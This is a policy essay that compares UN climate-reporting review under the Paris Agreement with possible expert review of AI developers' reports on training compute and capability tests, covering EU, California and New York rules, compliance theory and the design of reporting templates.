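# Facilitative expert review of self-reported data as a model for AI reporting regimes

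## What facilitative expert review is and which AI reporting duties it could serve

In facilitative expert review, outside experts examine a submitted report and respond with questions and advice, not a penalty or a verdict of breach. Its best-known use is under the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which each country estimates its own greenhouse-gas emissions and reports them to the United Nations. A team of experts, most of them nominated by other governments, then asks questions about the report, and the team's findings are published online. The team cannot fine a country, replace its figures or declare it in breach.

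Governments that regulate AI have a similar problem. They mostly have to take a developer's word for how much computation went into a model, which dangerous capabilities it was tested for, and how well the company guards its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The developer owns the logs and employs the people who ran the tests. Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government and some US states have created duties to report on such matters, but they have been much vaguer about who should read the reports and what that reader should do with a doubtful one.

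Climate officials have worked with self-reported data since the 1990s, largely for want of an alternative. The Consultative Group of Experts' *National GHG Inventories*, a set of training slides for the people who compile emissions figures, gives the practical reason: countries can only estimate most of their emissions, because nobody can measure every car on the road. The basic estimate is a multiplication,

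E = EF × AD,

where AD is the activity data (litres of petrol burnt, say), EF is the emission factor (carbon dioxide per litre) and E is the emission. The country supplies both numbers. An outsider who doubts the product has to ask where the two factors came from, and most of the Paris review consists of asking questions of that sort.

### The Paris system in outline

Article 13 of the agreement created the enhanced transparency framework, the system of reporting and review that all its members share. Governments settled the detailed rules in December 2018 in decision 18/CMA.1, which the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) published as *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). The convention's secretariat runs the process.

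A country starts with its national inventory, an estimate of its emissions and removals by source and year. Under UNFCCC (2018) rules, it must cover seven gases and five sectors in an unbroken annual series from 1990, with the latest year no more than two years before submission. The inventory consists of a set of common tables and a document explaining the methods. Developing countries that lack the capacity may report less, for example three gases instead of seven.

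The inventory then goes into the biennial transparency report that the country must submit. The report must also contain the information needed to track progress towards the country's own climate target (its "nationally determined contribution"). Developed countries must add the financial and technical support they gave to others. Countries "should" also provide information on adaptation to climate change, which in this kind of text means that they may leave it out. The least developed countries and small island states may choose whether to submit any of this information.

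The next step is the technical expert review, in which a team checks the inventory, the progress information and the support figures against the agreed rules, asks the country questions and writes up areas for improvement. These are called recommendations if they concern mandatory rules and encouragements if they concern optional ones. The review should take no more than twelve months.

Last, the country takes questions from other governments in a public session, which the rules call the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. Any government in the agreement may send written questions through an online platform. The country later gives a presentation in a working group and takes further questions. Registered observers may watch but not ask questions, and the secretariat makes the session available online. *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a discussion paper from the US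 climate-policy organisation C2ES, describes the session as a chance to build trust and share good practice, but also notes that it gives countries a reason to present their efforts in the best possible light.

The system is young. *Transparency Outlook* (Jigme, 2026), a presentation by a manager at the UN secretariat, puts the number of submitted reports at 129 as of February 2026, 87 of them from developing countries. It also lists 50 reviews carried out during 2025 and another 32 planned for the first quarter of 2026. For the European Union, the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* records a review week in Brussels in February 2025. Second reports are due by the end of 2026, and governments have given themselves until 2028 to revise the rules for the first time. Evidence on whether review improves data over many years therefore has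 to come mainly from the reviews conducted under the climate convention before the Paris Agreement.

### What reviewers may ask and what they may not judge

The framework is to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive", to respect national sovereignty and to avoid placing an "undue burden" on countries. The negotiators did not define these terms, so their meaning has to come from the procedures around them. Read that way, each term rules out something fairly specific.

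"Facilitative" means that the team gives the country a list of improvements instead of a pass or fail, and helps developing countries that need it identify where they lack capacity. "Non-intrusive" means that experts visit only with the country's consent and must protect any information it marks as confidential, even after the review ends. "Non-punitive" means that no finding, however serious, leads to a sanction, unlike under the earlier Kyoto Protocol.

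Because the review must respect sovereignty, it does not examine the country's political choices. It must also avoid undue burden, which limits how much work it can demand. The least developed countries and small island states may go through review as a group, and the secretariat does only a simplified check of an inventory in a year without a biennial report. The review may still be burdensome in practice. *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a set of slides from PATPA, a partnership of governments and practitioners working on climate reporting, includes one participant's complaint that answering review questions takes a lot of time and that reviewers find many small inconsistencies. The same participant considered the review key to better reporting.

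The process is still mandatory. Under the UNFCCC decision, a country "shall" cooperate with the review team and make every reasonable effort to answer all its questions, and the secretariat must publish the final review report. The consequences that follow are lenient. An AI regime based on this model would likewise combine a firm duty to report and respond with soft consequences for what the reports contain.

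The decision also contains a list of things that review teams shall not do. They may not make political judgments. They may not review:

- whether a country's target is adequate or appropriate, or whether it chose suitable indicators to track it
- whether its domestic climate policies are adequate
- whether it gives enough support to other countries
- whether a developing country that claims flexibility really needs it, or how long it gives itself to catch up.

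If a country promises to limit growth in its emissions to 20% by 2030, reviewers can ask which base year the promise refers to, whether the indicator matches its emissions inventory, and why its figure for 2015 has changed since last year's report, but they cannot write that the promise is too weak.

This limit does not fit AI well. A reviewer working under it could ask a developer how it ran a test for help with biological weapons, how many attempts the model got, and why the result differs from the previous model's, but could not say that the developer's threshold for unacceptable risk is too high or that the model should have stayed unreleased. Many people who want AI reporting want those judgments. The reason for the limit is also weaker for AI. Countries are sovereign equals and would not have agreed to reviews that covered their targets, whereas a company is subject to the government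 it reports to. A legislature could adopt the questioning and drop the ban on judging adequacy, but developers may then answer more guardedly, since a frank answer could count against them.

### Data quality, and two ways of checking a report

The stated aim of a review is better data, so it matters what "better" means. The decision borrows its definitions from the 2006 guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, and GHGMI's *Data quality principles from major GHG accounting protocols, standards, and guidelines* (2022) reproduces them beside those of other standards. Data quality has five components:

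- Transparency: the documentation is good enough for people outside the compiling team to understand how the figures came about. For an AI developer this would mean giving the method and inputs behind a number as well as the number.
- Completeness: the report covers every relevant source, sink and gas, and gives a reason for each gap. A developer that counted its main training run and forgot the later fine-tuning would fall short.
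- Consistency: differences between years reflect real differences in emissions and not a change of method. The AI counterpart is a safety test that means the same thing from one model to the next.
- Comparability: the categories and tables allow a reader to set one country beside another.
- Accuracy: the figures are neither too high nor too low "so far as can be judged", and the compilers have tried to remove bias.

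*Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), part of an IPCC update of the guidelines, still equates the quality of an inventory with these five principles and leaves the 2006 section on quality unchanged. Agreement with the real world is one of the five, and the guidelines qualify it, so a country can become more transparent, complete, consistent and comparable while its total stays wrong.

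AI reports come from companies, so their nearest corporate precedent is the GHG Protocol, the leading standard for corporate emissions accounts. The texts collected by GHGMI show that its list of principles has "relevance" where the IPCC's has comparability. Its wording stresses the decision-making needs of the inventory's users and comparison over time within one company. A regulator who wants to compare two AI developers' reports would probably have to prescribe common categories, since the GHG Protocol does not list comparison between companies among its principles.

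The other distinction is what a check compares the report with. The Consultative Group of Experts uses "validation" for checking that the compilers followed the prescribed method, and "verification" for checking that the numbers reflect true emissions. The IPCC chapter *Quality Assurance / Quality Control and Verification* (Winiwarter, Mangino and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three kinds of checking. Quality control is compilers' routine checking of their own work. Quality assurance is review by people who had no direct part in that work, preferably independent third parties. The chapter uses "verification" only for methods external to the inventory that use independent data, such as another body's estimate or measurements of the atmosphere.

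In either vocabulary, the technical expert review is mostly a check against rules. In a country with a lot of smuggled petrol, statisticians could multiply official fuel sales by the correct emission factor, document every step and fill in every table. A review team could find nothing to correct, and the emissions total would still be too low because official sales leave out the smuggled fuel.

Under UNFCCC rules, each country should cross-check its estimate of carbon dioxide from burning fuel against a second estimate, the "reference approach", which starts from the national fuel supply instead of from the sectors that burn the fuel. Reviewers can ask about a large gap between the two. But the country makes both estimates from its own statistics, and the smuggled petrol would be missing from both.

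Once a developer releases an AI model, outsiders can verify the reported test results in the strict sense by running tests themselves and comparing the results. They cannot do this for a model that exists only inside the company, and they cannot directly measure how much computation went into a finished model.

### The AI reports that a review could examine

Most of the duties in the table below start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOP per second, which looks much the same on the page, is the speed of a chip.) Like an emission, training compute is usually an estimate. For the common type of language model a standard approximation is

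training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's learned numbers and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two, so a developer that left half its training text out of the count could miss a legal duty altogether. There is also a second route to the figure, from the number of chips, their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use. A reviewer could ask for both and query the gap, much as climate reviewers do with fuel.

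The duties come from five texts. The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding law, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary document that developers sign to show how they comply with the Act. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) covered the whole United States. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, are state laws. The entries reflect the law as of October 2026.

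| Duty | Who reports | What, and to whom | Threshold | In force in December 2026? | Must anyone review the content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: notification | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Notice that the model meets the threshold, to the European Commission | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, since August 2025 | Only if the provider disputes the classification; the Commission must then assess its arguments |
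| Code of Practice: Model Report | Signatories with such a model | How they assessed and reduced systemic risks, to the EU AI Office | As above | Yes, for signatories | No fixed duty to review each report; the AI Office may ask questions |
| Executive Order 14110 | Companies developing the largest models | Training plans, security of weights and safety-test results, to the federal government | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No |
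| SB 53: transparency report | Frontier developers, with more detail from those above $500 million in annual revenue | Facts about a new model and, from large developers, its risk assessments; published online | 10^26 operations | Yes, since January 2026 | No |
| SB 53: internal-use summaries | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for models used in-house, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 10^26 operations | Yes, since January 2026 | No |
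| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and transparency reports, published; safety incidents, to the state | 10^26 operations | No; from January 2027 | No expert review of each report |

The last column is nearly empty, which is the reason to consider a Paris-style review. The EU is the easiest place to try one because Model Reports already go to an office whose staff can send questions back. California's transparency reports go to the public, so the legislature would first have to name someone to ask the questions.

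Facilitative review also suits some content better than others. A figure for training compute is much like an emissions estimate, in that it has a method and inputs and a reviewer could recalculate it. Most of a Model Report is argument about why a threat is unlikely or why a safeguard is strong enough. A reviewer can establish whether the required parts are there and whether the cited evidence is relevant to the claim. The five principles, which climate scientists wrote for tables of numbers, are less useful for judging whether the argument is sound.

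## Which reporting faults a review without sanctions can correct

A wrong figure in a report can result from a slip, a lack of expertise, an unclear rule, work left undone or a lie. Reviewers usually see only the figure, but how much their questions achieve depends on the cause.

Suppose that a developer reports that its model completed 10% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, when a well-run test would have given 30%. The case is invented, but any of five causes could explain it:

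- Honest error: a scoring script marked correct solutions as failures. A reviewer who asks for a sample of scored answers may expose the bug, and the developer will probably be glad to fix it. Questioning works best here, provided that something looks odd enough to prompt the question.
- Lack of capacity: nobody at the company knew how to set up the tools with which the model performs best. Questions can show the developer what is missing, but somebody still has to supply the skill.
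- Ambiguous rules: the rule requires a test of "the model" without saying whether the model may use tools or how many attempts it gets. A question brings out which reading the developer chose, so readers at least learn what the 10% means. Only the body that wrote the rule can get every developer to use the same reading.
- Neglect: the company tested an early version and never repeated the test on the final one. A question with a deadline makes this somebody's job, as long as the company minds having an unanswered question on record.
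- Deliberate omission: the company ran the better test, got 30% and left the result out. It already knows what the reviewer is trying to find out. A question helps only if it is so specific that the company must disclose the result or lie outright, and reviewers rarely know enough to ask it.

Developers have an incentive to blame reporting faults on the more forgivable causes. A company that left out a result on purpose can claim that it understood the rule differently, and if the rule is vague, a reviewer will struggle to show otherwise. A regulator therefore never knows exactly how many faults have each cause, and much of the dispute over reviews without sanctions is about these proportions.

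### The case for help over punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made the best-known argument that most treaty breaches are not deliberate. Political scientists call their approach the managerial school because it treats a breach as a problem to manage. In their account, states seldom breach a treaty after weighing up the gains. More often, they breach it because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or expertise to do what they promised, or the promised change takes years.

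They assume, without claiming to have proved it, that states generally tend to comply. They argue that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, because there is no sensible way to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible because governments save effort by following a rule instead of weighing its drawbacks again each time, governments mostly sign treaties that suit them, and officials feel bound by law.

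Chayes and Chayes give an example from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their yearly consumption of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. More generally, Chayes and Chayes attribute missing reports to weak administration or low priority at home. Low priority is the fault listed above as neglect, and help alone will not correct it.

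For the remaining cases they rely on persuasion. An accused state has to give reasons and other governments examine them, which gradually eliminates the honest excuses until only a few wilful breaches are left. Their example is a Soviet early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk. A treaty required such radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, but this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said for years that the radar tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

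This case is weaker evidence for questioning without penalties than it looks, because a radar of that size is very hard to hide and the United States had tied progress on further arms agreements to the outcome. A reviewer looking for a withheld test result would have neither advantage. Chayes and Chayes themselves allow for coercion in egregious cases.

### The case for sanctions

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but deny that this makes punishment unimportant, because states avoid making treaties that they expect members to break. The paper compares the mistake to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras with fewer rehearsals play no more of them. Those orchestras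 may have switched to easier pieces.

They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In an illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut needs the threat of two periods of retaliation, and even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishment.

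The depth of a reporting duty is the difference between what a company must disclose and what it would have published anyway. If a law requires only facts that developers already put in their launch documents, nearly all of them will comply. Their compliance would reveal little about whether they would report a test result that could delay a launch.

Downs and colleagues also give examples of false reporting that a lack of capacity cannot explain. Under a naval treaty between the world wars, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew of or suspected, so detecting them made little difference.

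Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international agency limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but the limits worked poorly because nobody could easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 it required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance came close to 100%. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily check for a tank. Downs and colleagues add that officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both probably mattered, and the case does not show what easier checking would have achieved without the threat of detention.

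The enforcement school has weak points too. Downs and colleagues chose their cases as counterexamples and do not present them as typical, and they concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. The two schools are compatible, since help can deal with incapacity and unclear rules while sanctions address neglect and deceit. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, also recommend a mixture, although they divide the theories differently, into a "logic of consequences" (people weigh costs and benefits) and a "logic of appropriateness" (people do what they think is expected of them). The amount of deceit remains an open question and cannot be inferred from a high rate of compliance.

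### Transparency as a substitute for action

Other critics doubt that even accurate reports change much. Gupta and van Asselt (2019), in *Transparency in multilateral climate politics*, argue that seeing what each country is doing leads less directly to countries holding one another to account than is commonly believed. Gupta, van Asselt and colleagues (2025), in *Climate transparency's unmet promises*, argue that accountability needs an agreed standard and a judgement on whether a country has met it, and that the climate reviews have neither. They also see no tendency for the countries that report most extensively to promise the most. Gupta and van Deursen (2025), in *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime*, warn that even when reports contain politically important facts, there may be nobody who uses them to demand an answer.

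A stronger accusation is that reporting substitutes for cutting emissions. In the Wageningen University & Research interview *Mitigation of climate change and international policy*, Aarti Gupta complains about endless reports and requests for more data when rich countries should be cutting emissions. According to Gupta and colleagues, transparency has been the most prominent item on the agenda of UN climate talks over three decades, and the secretariat's transparency division received the largest share of the core budget in 2024. Reporting takes up a lot of attention, but these facts don't show that governments would otherwise have spent that attention on cutting emissions.

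One criticism of the data is that each donor country decides for itself what counts as climate finance, so a $50 million loan can look the same as a $50 million grant (Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts, 2019, *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact*). A reviewer can ask for the method but cannot impose a definition that governments failed to agree on. Weikmans and colleagues add that the Paris system has no means of dealing with a country that is politically unwilling to take part.

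Weikmans and colleagues describe six ways information could lead to stronger climate policy. Officials who compile the data may notice the gap between promises and policies. Campaigners abroad, opponents at home and other governments may use the data to apply pressure. Better records of aid may persuade poorer countries to promise more, and the national reports feed into a worldwide stocktake every five years. They call the link between information and stronger policy largely untested, and most of these routes depend on people other than the reviewers.

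Chayes and Chayes reply instead that weak duties can become stronger. The ozone treaties began in 1985 with little more than cooperation on research. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same date. Downs and colleagues find this less convincing because most of the early cuts in emissions came before countries had ratified the 1987 protocol.

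A facilitative review of AI reports could correct the 10% in the hacking test to 30% and still fail by the critics' standard, because nobody acts on the corrected figure. The risk of substitution is real if legislators treat a reporting duty as a replacement for limits on dangerous models, but less serious if they adopt the duty to learn what limits to set.

### What carries over to a few rich, competing companies

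Lack of capacity explains reporting faults much less well in AI than in climate. Weikmans and colleagues note that by mid-2019 only 46 of 156 developing countries had submitted a climate report due in 2014, though 76 of the 156 could choose when to submit. Many observers blame limited capacity. A company that can pay to train a frontier model can pay people to write a report about it. But it may lack a method, because there is no agreed way to measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Useful help would mostly be shared test methods, although smaller developers might also need staff or money.

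Ambiguity as a cause of reporting faults applies well to AI, because the rules are new and many of the terms are unsettled. But companies also have good lawyers, who can exploit unclear rules deliberately. Chayes and Chayes describe how US trade lawyers under President Nixon got around a ban on import quotas by having Japanese steelmakers "volunteer" to limit their sales. Chayes and Chayes also warn that more detailed rules create loopholes of their own.

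The argument from consent is weaker for companies. States negotiate treaties and may refuse to join, which is part of why Chayes and Chayes expect states to comply. A company can lobby against a law but has to obey it if it stays in the market. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice do choose to join, but that raises the orchestra problem again, because good compliance may mean that the code contains little they found hard to accept.

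The practical objection to sanctions is also weaker for companies than for states. Sanctions between states are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, whereas a government can fine a company that sells in its territory. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing on US environmental law, concluded that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. He also wanted more help for firms, and mandatory disclosure in addition to enforcement. US environmental law is closer to AI regulation than a treaty is, because it concerns companies under national law.

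A developer in a competitive market may also gain a lot by hiding a bad result, since a delay of a few weeks can send customers to a rival. The political scientist Dai notes that theorists usually expect information about compliance to work through reciprocity or reputation. Reciprocity is of little use here, so a review without fines must rely almost entirely on reputation. A country can answer another's broken tariff promise by raising its own tariffs, but a developer that answers a rival's concealment by hiding its own test results mainly harms the public.

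### When concealment pays

A company with a damaging fact to report gains by concealing it if

G > p × (R + F),

where G is the gain from concealment, p is the chance that somebody detects it, R is the resulting loss of reputation in money terms, and F is the fine. In a purely facilitative review F is zero, which leaves G > p × R.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that concealment lets a company release a model a month early and earn an extra $20 million. If the chance of detection is 10% and the loss of reputation would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so concealment is profitable. To remove the incentive, the chance of detection would have to rise to 40%, or the reputational loss to $200 million. If neither changed, a fine of $150 million on detection would have the same effect. Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment must hurt the offender at least as much as the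 offense benefited it, whether or not that seems fair. When detection is uncertain, the punishment must be a good deal larger than the gain, because the offender will sometimes escape it.

Reviewers can raise p by asking for the underlying records and comparing answers, and they can raise R by publishing what they find. If their findings stay confidential, R is smaller because it includes only the damage to the company's standing with the regulator. Barring reviewers from declaring a breach probably lowers R too, since news outlets rarely cover a list of "areas for improvement".

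Members of the managerial school can reasonably reply that discovery can also take away the gain. If reviewers find the omission before the model is released, and the company then has to delay the release, it loses the $20 million. The condition becomes (1 − p) × G > p × R, and a detection rate of about 29%, rather than 40%, is enough to deter the omission. A review that ends after the release does not lower the required rate.

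Companies do not run this calculation for every line of a report. Large organisations work by routine, as Chayes and Chayes say of governments, so most entries will come from somebody following a procedure. The condition is more useful for identifying entries that deserve suspicion, such as a result that would delay a launch or bring the model under stricter rules.

### The faults that remain after a review

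Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a set of reports contains 20 faults. Five are deliberate, and the other 15 count as "honest", whatever their cause. Reviewers get 60% of the honest faults corrected and 10% of the deliberate ones. The fractions in the table are averages over many such sets.

| | Before review | Corrected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest faults | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Deliberate faults | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
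| All faults | 20 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Deliberate share | 25% | | 43% |

Nearly half the faults are gone from the reports, including a small share of the deliberate ones, but a remaining fault is now much more likely to be deliberate. The deliberate share rises whenever reviewers correct honest faults at a higher rate than deliberate ones. If they caught 90% of the honest faults, only six faults would remain, and 75% of those would be deliberate.

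A regulator can reasonably rely more on reviewed data for many purposes, such as learning which test methods developers use. It should be more careful with figures a company has reason to understate or overstate. Honest errors can be too high or too low and partly cancel out, but deliberate omissions nearly always make a model look safer, so the errors left after a review are more skewed in that direction.

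The regulator also cannot count on persuasion to isolate the wilful cases, because persuasion only isolates faults that reviewers have noticed and a company refuses to fix. An unnoticed omission leaves no open question and looks just like an honest entry in the published findings. A regulator that takes a clean review as proof of honesty may cut back its own tests, inspections and whistle-blower protection, which are the checks most likely to find the 4.5 deliberate faults.

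## Designing a report that outsiders can check and compare

An omission is easier to notice when it leaves an empty cell in a table. A company that reports in prose can leave out a test without leaving a visible gap, so a reviewer has to think of the test before asking about it. The climate regime reduces this problem with a fixed format. Countries fill in common tables, explain their methods in a separate document, use standard codes for gaps, and give reasons when a figure changes.

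### How the climate format exposes problems

Under UNFCCC rules, every country reports its emissions by source and gas in the same cells of common tables. In an accompanying document, each country explains why it chose its methods and names the sources of its activity data and emission factors.

Identical tables let reviewers calculate figures that the country did not calculate itself. For example, they can divide the reported emissions from petrol by the reported litres to get an "implied emission factor", which should be about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre. A country with an implied factor of 1.5 probably has one of the two figures wrong, and the written document may show which. According to the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), the experts who lead review teams want the secretariat's simplified reports to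 include the ranges it uses to analyse these factors.

When a country has no number for a cell, it must enter a notation key. The table lists the five main keys, with possible uses in AI reports.

| Key | Meaning in a climate report | Possible use in an AI report | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO (not occurring) | The country has no such activity | The company did not use this training stage | Whether another part of the report mentions the stage |
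| NE (not estimated) | The activity may exist, but the country made no estimate | The company did not run this test on the final model | Why not, and whether the gap matters |
| NA (not applicable) | The activity exists but does not emit this gas | A test with images, for a model that only accepts text | Whether the model really lacks the feature |
| IE (included elsewhere) | The figure is part of another row | Fine-tuning is part of the total for the main training run | Whether the other row really includes it |
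| C (confidential) | The figure would reveal confidential information | The number of chips | The figure itself, if the reviewer has confidential access |

"NE" (not estimated) is the easiest key to abuse, so the rules limit its use for small sources. A country may call a source insignificant only if its likely emissions are below 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. All such sources together must stay below 0.1% of the national total. For a country that emits 400 million tonnes a year, the limits are 200,000 tonnes for one source and 400,000 for all of them together. Once a country has estimated a source that continues to emit, it must keep reporting it. The lead reviewers want the secretariat to get better at spotting keys that have changed since the last submission, because a change from a number to "NE" may mean that the country has stopped estimating the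 source.

AI regulators would need their own limit on what developers can leave out. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, suggests that developers need not report details of training techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator requests them. It reasons that compute estimates are not much more precise than that. But for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% is 10^25, the EU's threshold for a whole model. The limit is reasonable for deciding whether a very large model is above the threshold, but too loose for a model just below it.

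The wording of each rule determines how firmly a reviewer can respond to a gap. A country "shall" submit the inventory tables, so a team that finds them missing makes a recommendation. Developed countries may report the "grant equivalent" of a loan (how much of it amounts to a gift) voluntarily, so a missing value leads at most to an encouragement. Under the lead reviewers' guidance, the team makes no comment if the country's report already explains that the value is unavailable. If the country explains this only during the review, the team encourages it to add the explanation to the report. This gives countries a small incentive to explain gaps before anyone asks. Drafters of an AI form would likewise have to mark each row as mandatory or optional, or reviewers would have to guess how seriously to take an empty one.

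A country that improves its method must recalculate earlier years with it, report the new figures and explain how they affect the trend. Otherwise the new method alone can make emissions appear to have fallen. Suppose, similarly, that an AI company's model solved 20% of the tasks in a hacking test last year with three attempts per task, and this year's model solves 35% with ten. If the company reruns the old model with ten attempts and it solves 32%, most of the apparent progress came from the extra attempts.

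Countries must also state how uncertain their figures are, both for single sources and for the total. In the simplest method, the percentage uncertainties of two independent factors in a multiplication combine as

U = √(U₁² + U₂²).

If petrol sales are uncertain by 3% and the emission factor by 4%, the emissions calculated from them are uncertain by 5%. A reviewer can then see whether a 2% fall since last year is likely to be real, and which input is more worth improving.

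Finally, a developing country that needs flexibility can declare it instead of quietly reporting less. It must name the rule it cannot meet, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will comply. A UNFCCC negotiating draft proposed marking these gaps with a separate notation key, "FX", together with an explanation, and governments adopted the key in 2021. Readers can then tell a declared gap from an overlooked emissions source. A small AI developer that cannot afford a trial with human volunteers could use a similar key, although a regulator would have little reason to copy the rule that reviewers must accept the claim of incapacity.

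### The five quality principles applied to AI disclosures

A report should be transparent enough for an outsider to repeat its calculations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should document the method, assumptions and uncertainties behind their training compute figures. In an example in the annex, the Commission multiplied 370,000 hours of chip time by the chip's peak speed and by an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve) of 50%, and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for one language model. The Joint Research Centre puts the usual utilisation range for language models at 20% to 60%. A reader needs to know the 50% assumption to work out that the total may be two and a half times too high.

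*Completeness.* No one can tell whether a figure is complete without a list of what it should include. The Commission has listed what to count as compute, although it expects the list to change. If a company generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It does not have to count safety testing, failed experiments, or the training of a "parent" model whose outputs it used to train the new one.

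Experts would not all choose the same list of things to count. The Joint Research Centre recommended leaving out synthetic data because a company can reuse it for other models, but acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble mentions it among the things to count. Without a common list, two honest companies could report quite different totals for the same work.

The Code of Practice lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It does not list tests, so a reviewer who would easily notice a missing risk may not notice a missing test.

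*Consistency.* The Commission's guidelines define "training compute" in two ways, which makes a company's successive models harder to compare than necessary. For an ordinary general-purpose model, they count only the computation that directly updated the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, they use the cumulative total, which also includes work such as generating private synthetic data. A company whose new model approaches the threshold may therefore report an increase that comes partly from the change of definition. Reporting both figures for both models would let readers compare them on the same definition.

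Companies' figures are comparable only if they count the same way, and even a simple unit can be counted in two ways. Another model in the Commission's annex went through 61 billion tokens of text 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. A company could correctly give either number as the size of its training data, but only the 10 trillion belongs in the formula for compute. Using 61 billion would give a result 164 times too low. Operations can also be counted differently. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report half as much computation.

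*Accuracy.* The Commission accepts compute figures that are off by up to 30% in either direction. AI companies have no similar margin for tests of dangerous capabilities, and an ordinary statistical margin would be misleading on its own. If a model solves 10% of 100 hacking tasks, the sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way, but the same model might solve 30% of them with the right tools. Setting up the tools badly nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is, so a report should give the sampling error and describe how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

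### What the current AI templates let readers compare

The EU already has a standard form for general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that brings together the information required by the AI Act. Some rows are easy to compare. Companies tick boxes for the types of input and output and the kinds of training data, and give the energy used in training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. The AI Office receives the information only on request. It can get the number of parameters to the same precision, while national authorities and companies that build on the model see one of eight size bands.

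Some of the form's numbers are of limited use to outsiders. The form has a row for the total number of parameters, but many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the amount of computation depends on the active ones. If a model has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 400 billion per token, putting the total into the standard formula would give four times the right answer. The amounts of training data are also hard to compare because each company defines its own unit, such as tokens, documents or hours of video, according to a copy of the form published by Dastra, a data-protection software company.

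The form also has only one code, "N/A", for entries without a value. A company enters it if its model is not a modified version of another, if the model has no defined maximum input size, or if the company cannot estimate the energy used because its supplier of computing power withheld the data. A figure is missing only in the last case. The company must then describe the missing information in the next row, but anyone searching a hundred forms for gaps would still have to read every "N/A". Separate codes for "not applicable" and "not estimated" would fix this with almost no extra work.

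Much of the rest of the form is free text, with a recommended 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main design choices. A reviewer can learn a lot from honest answers of this length, but two companies may use the space to describe different things. Signatories may also use a different layout, as long as they document the same information. The climate regime is stricter about layout, since a country that reports its tables in another format can expect a recommendation to use the common one.

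The EU's template for the public summary of training content covers a narrower subject. Providers must publish a completed copy, and those whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The template divides data into fixed categories, such as public datasets, licensed data, web pages and synthetic data. It also includes a list of the most heavily used websites (for large companies, the top 10% by amount of content), which readers could compare across companies line by line. The size bands are much cruder, since the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens and two companies in it could differ by a factor of 10,000.

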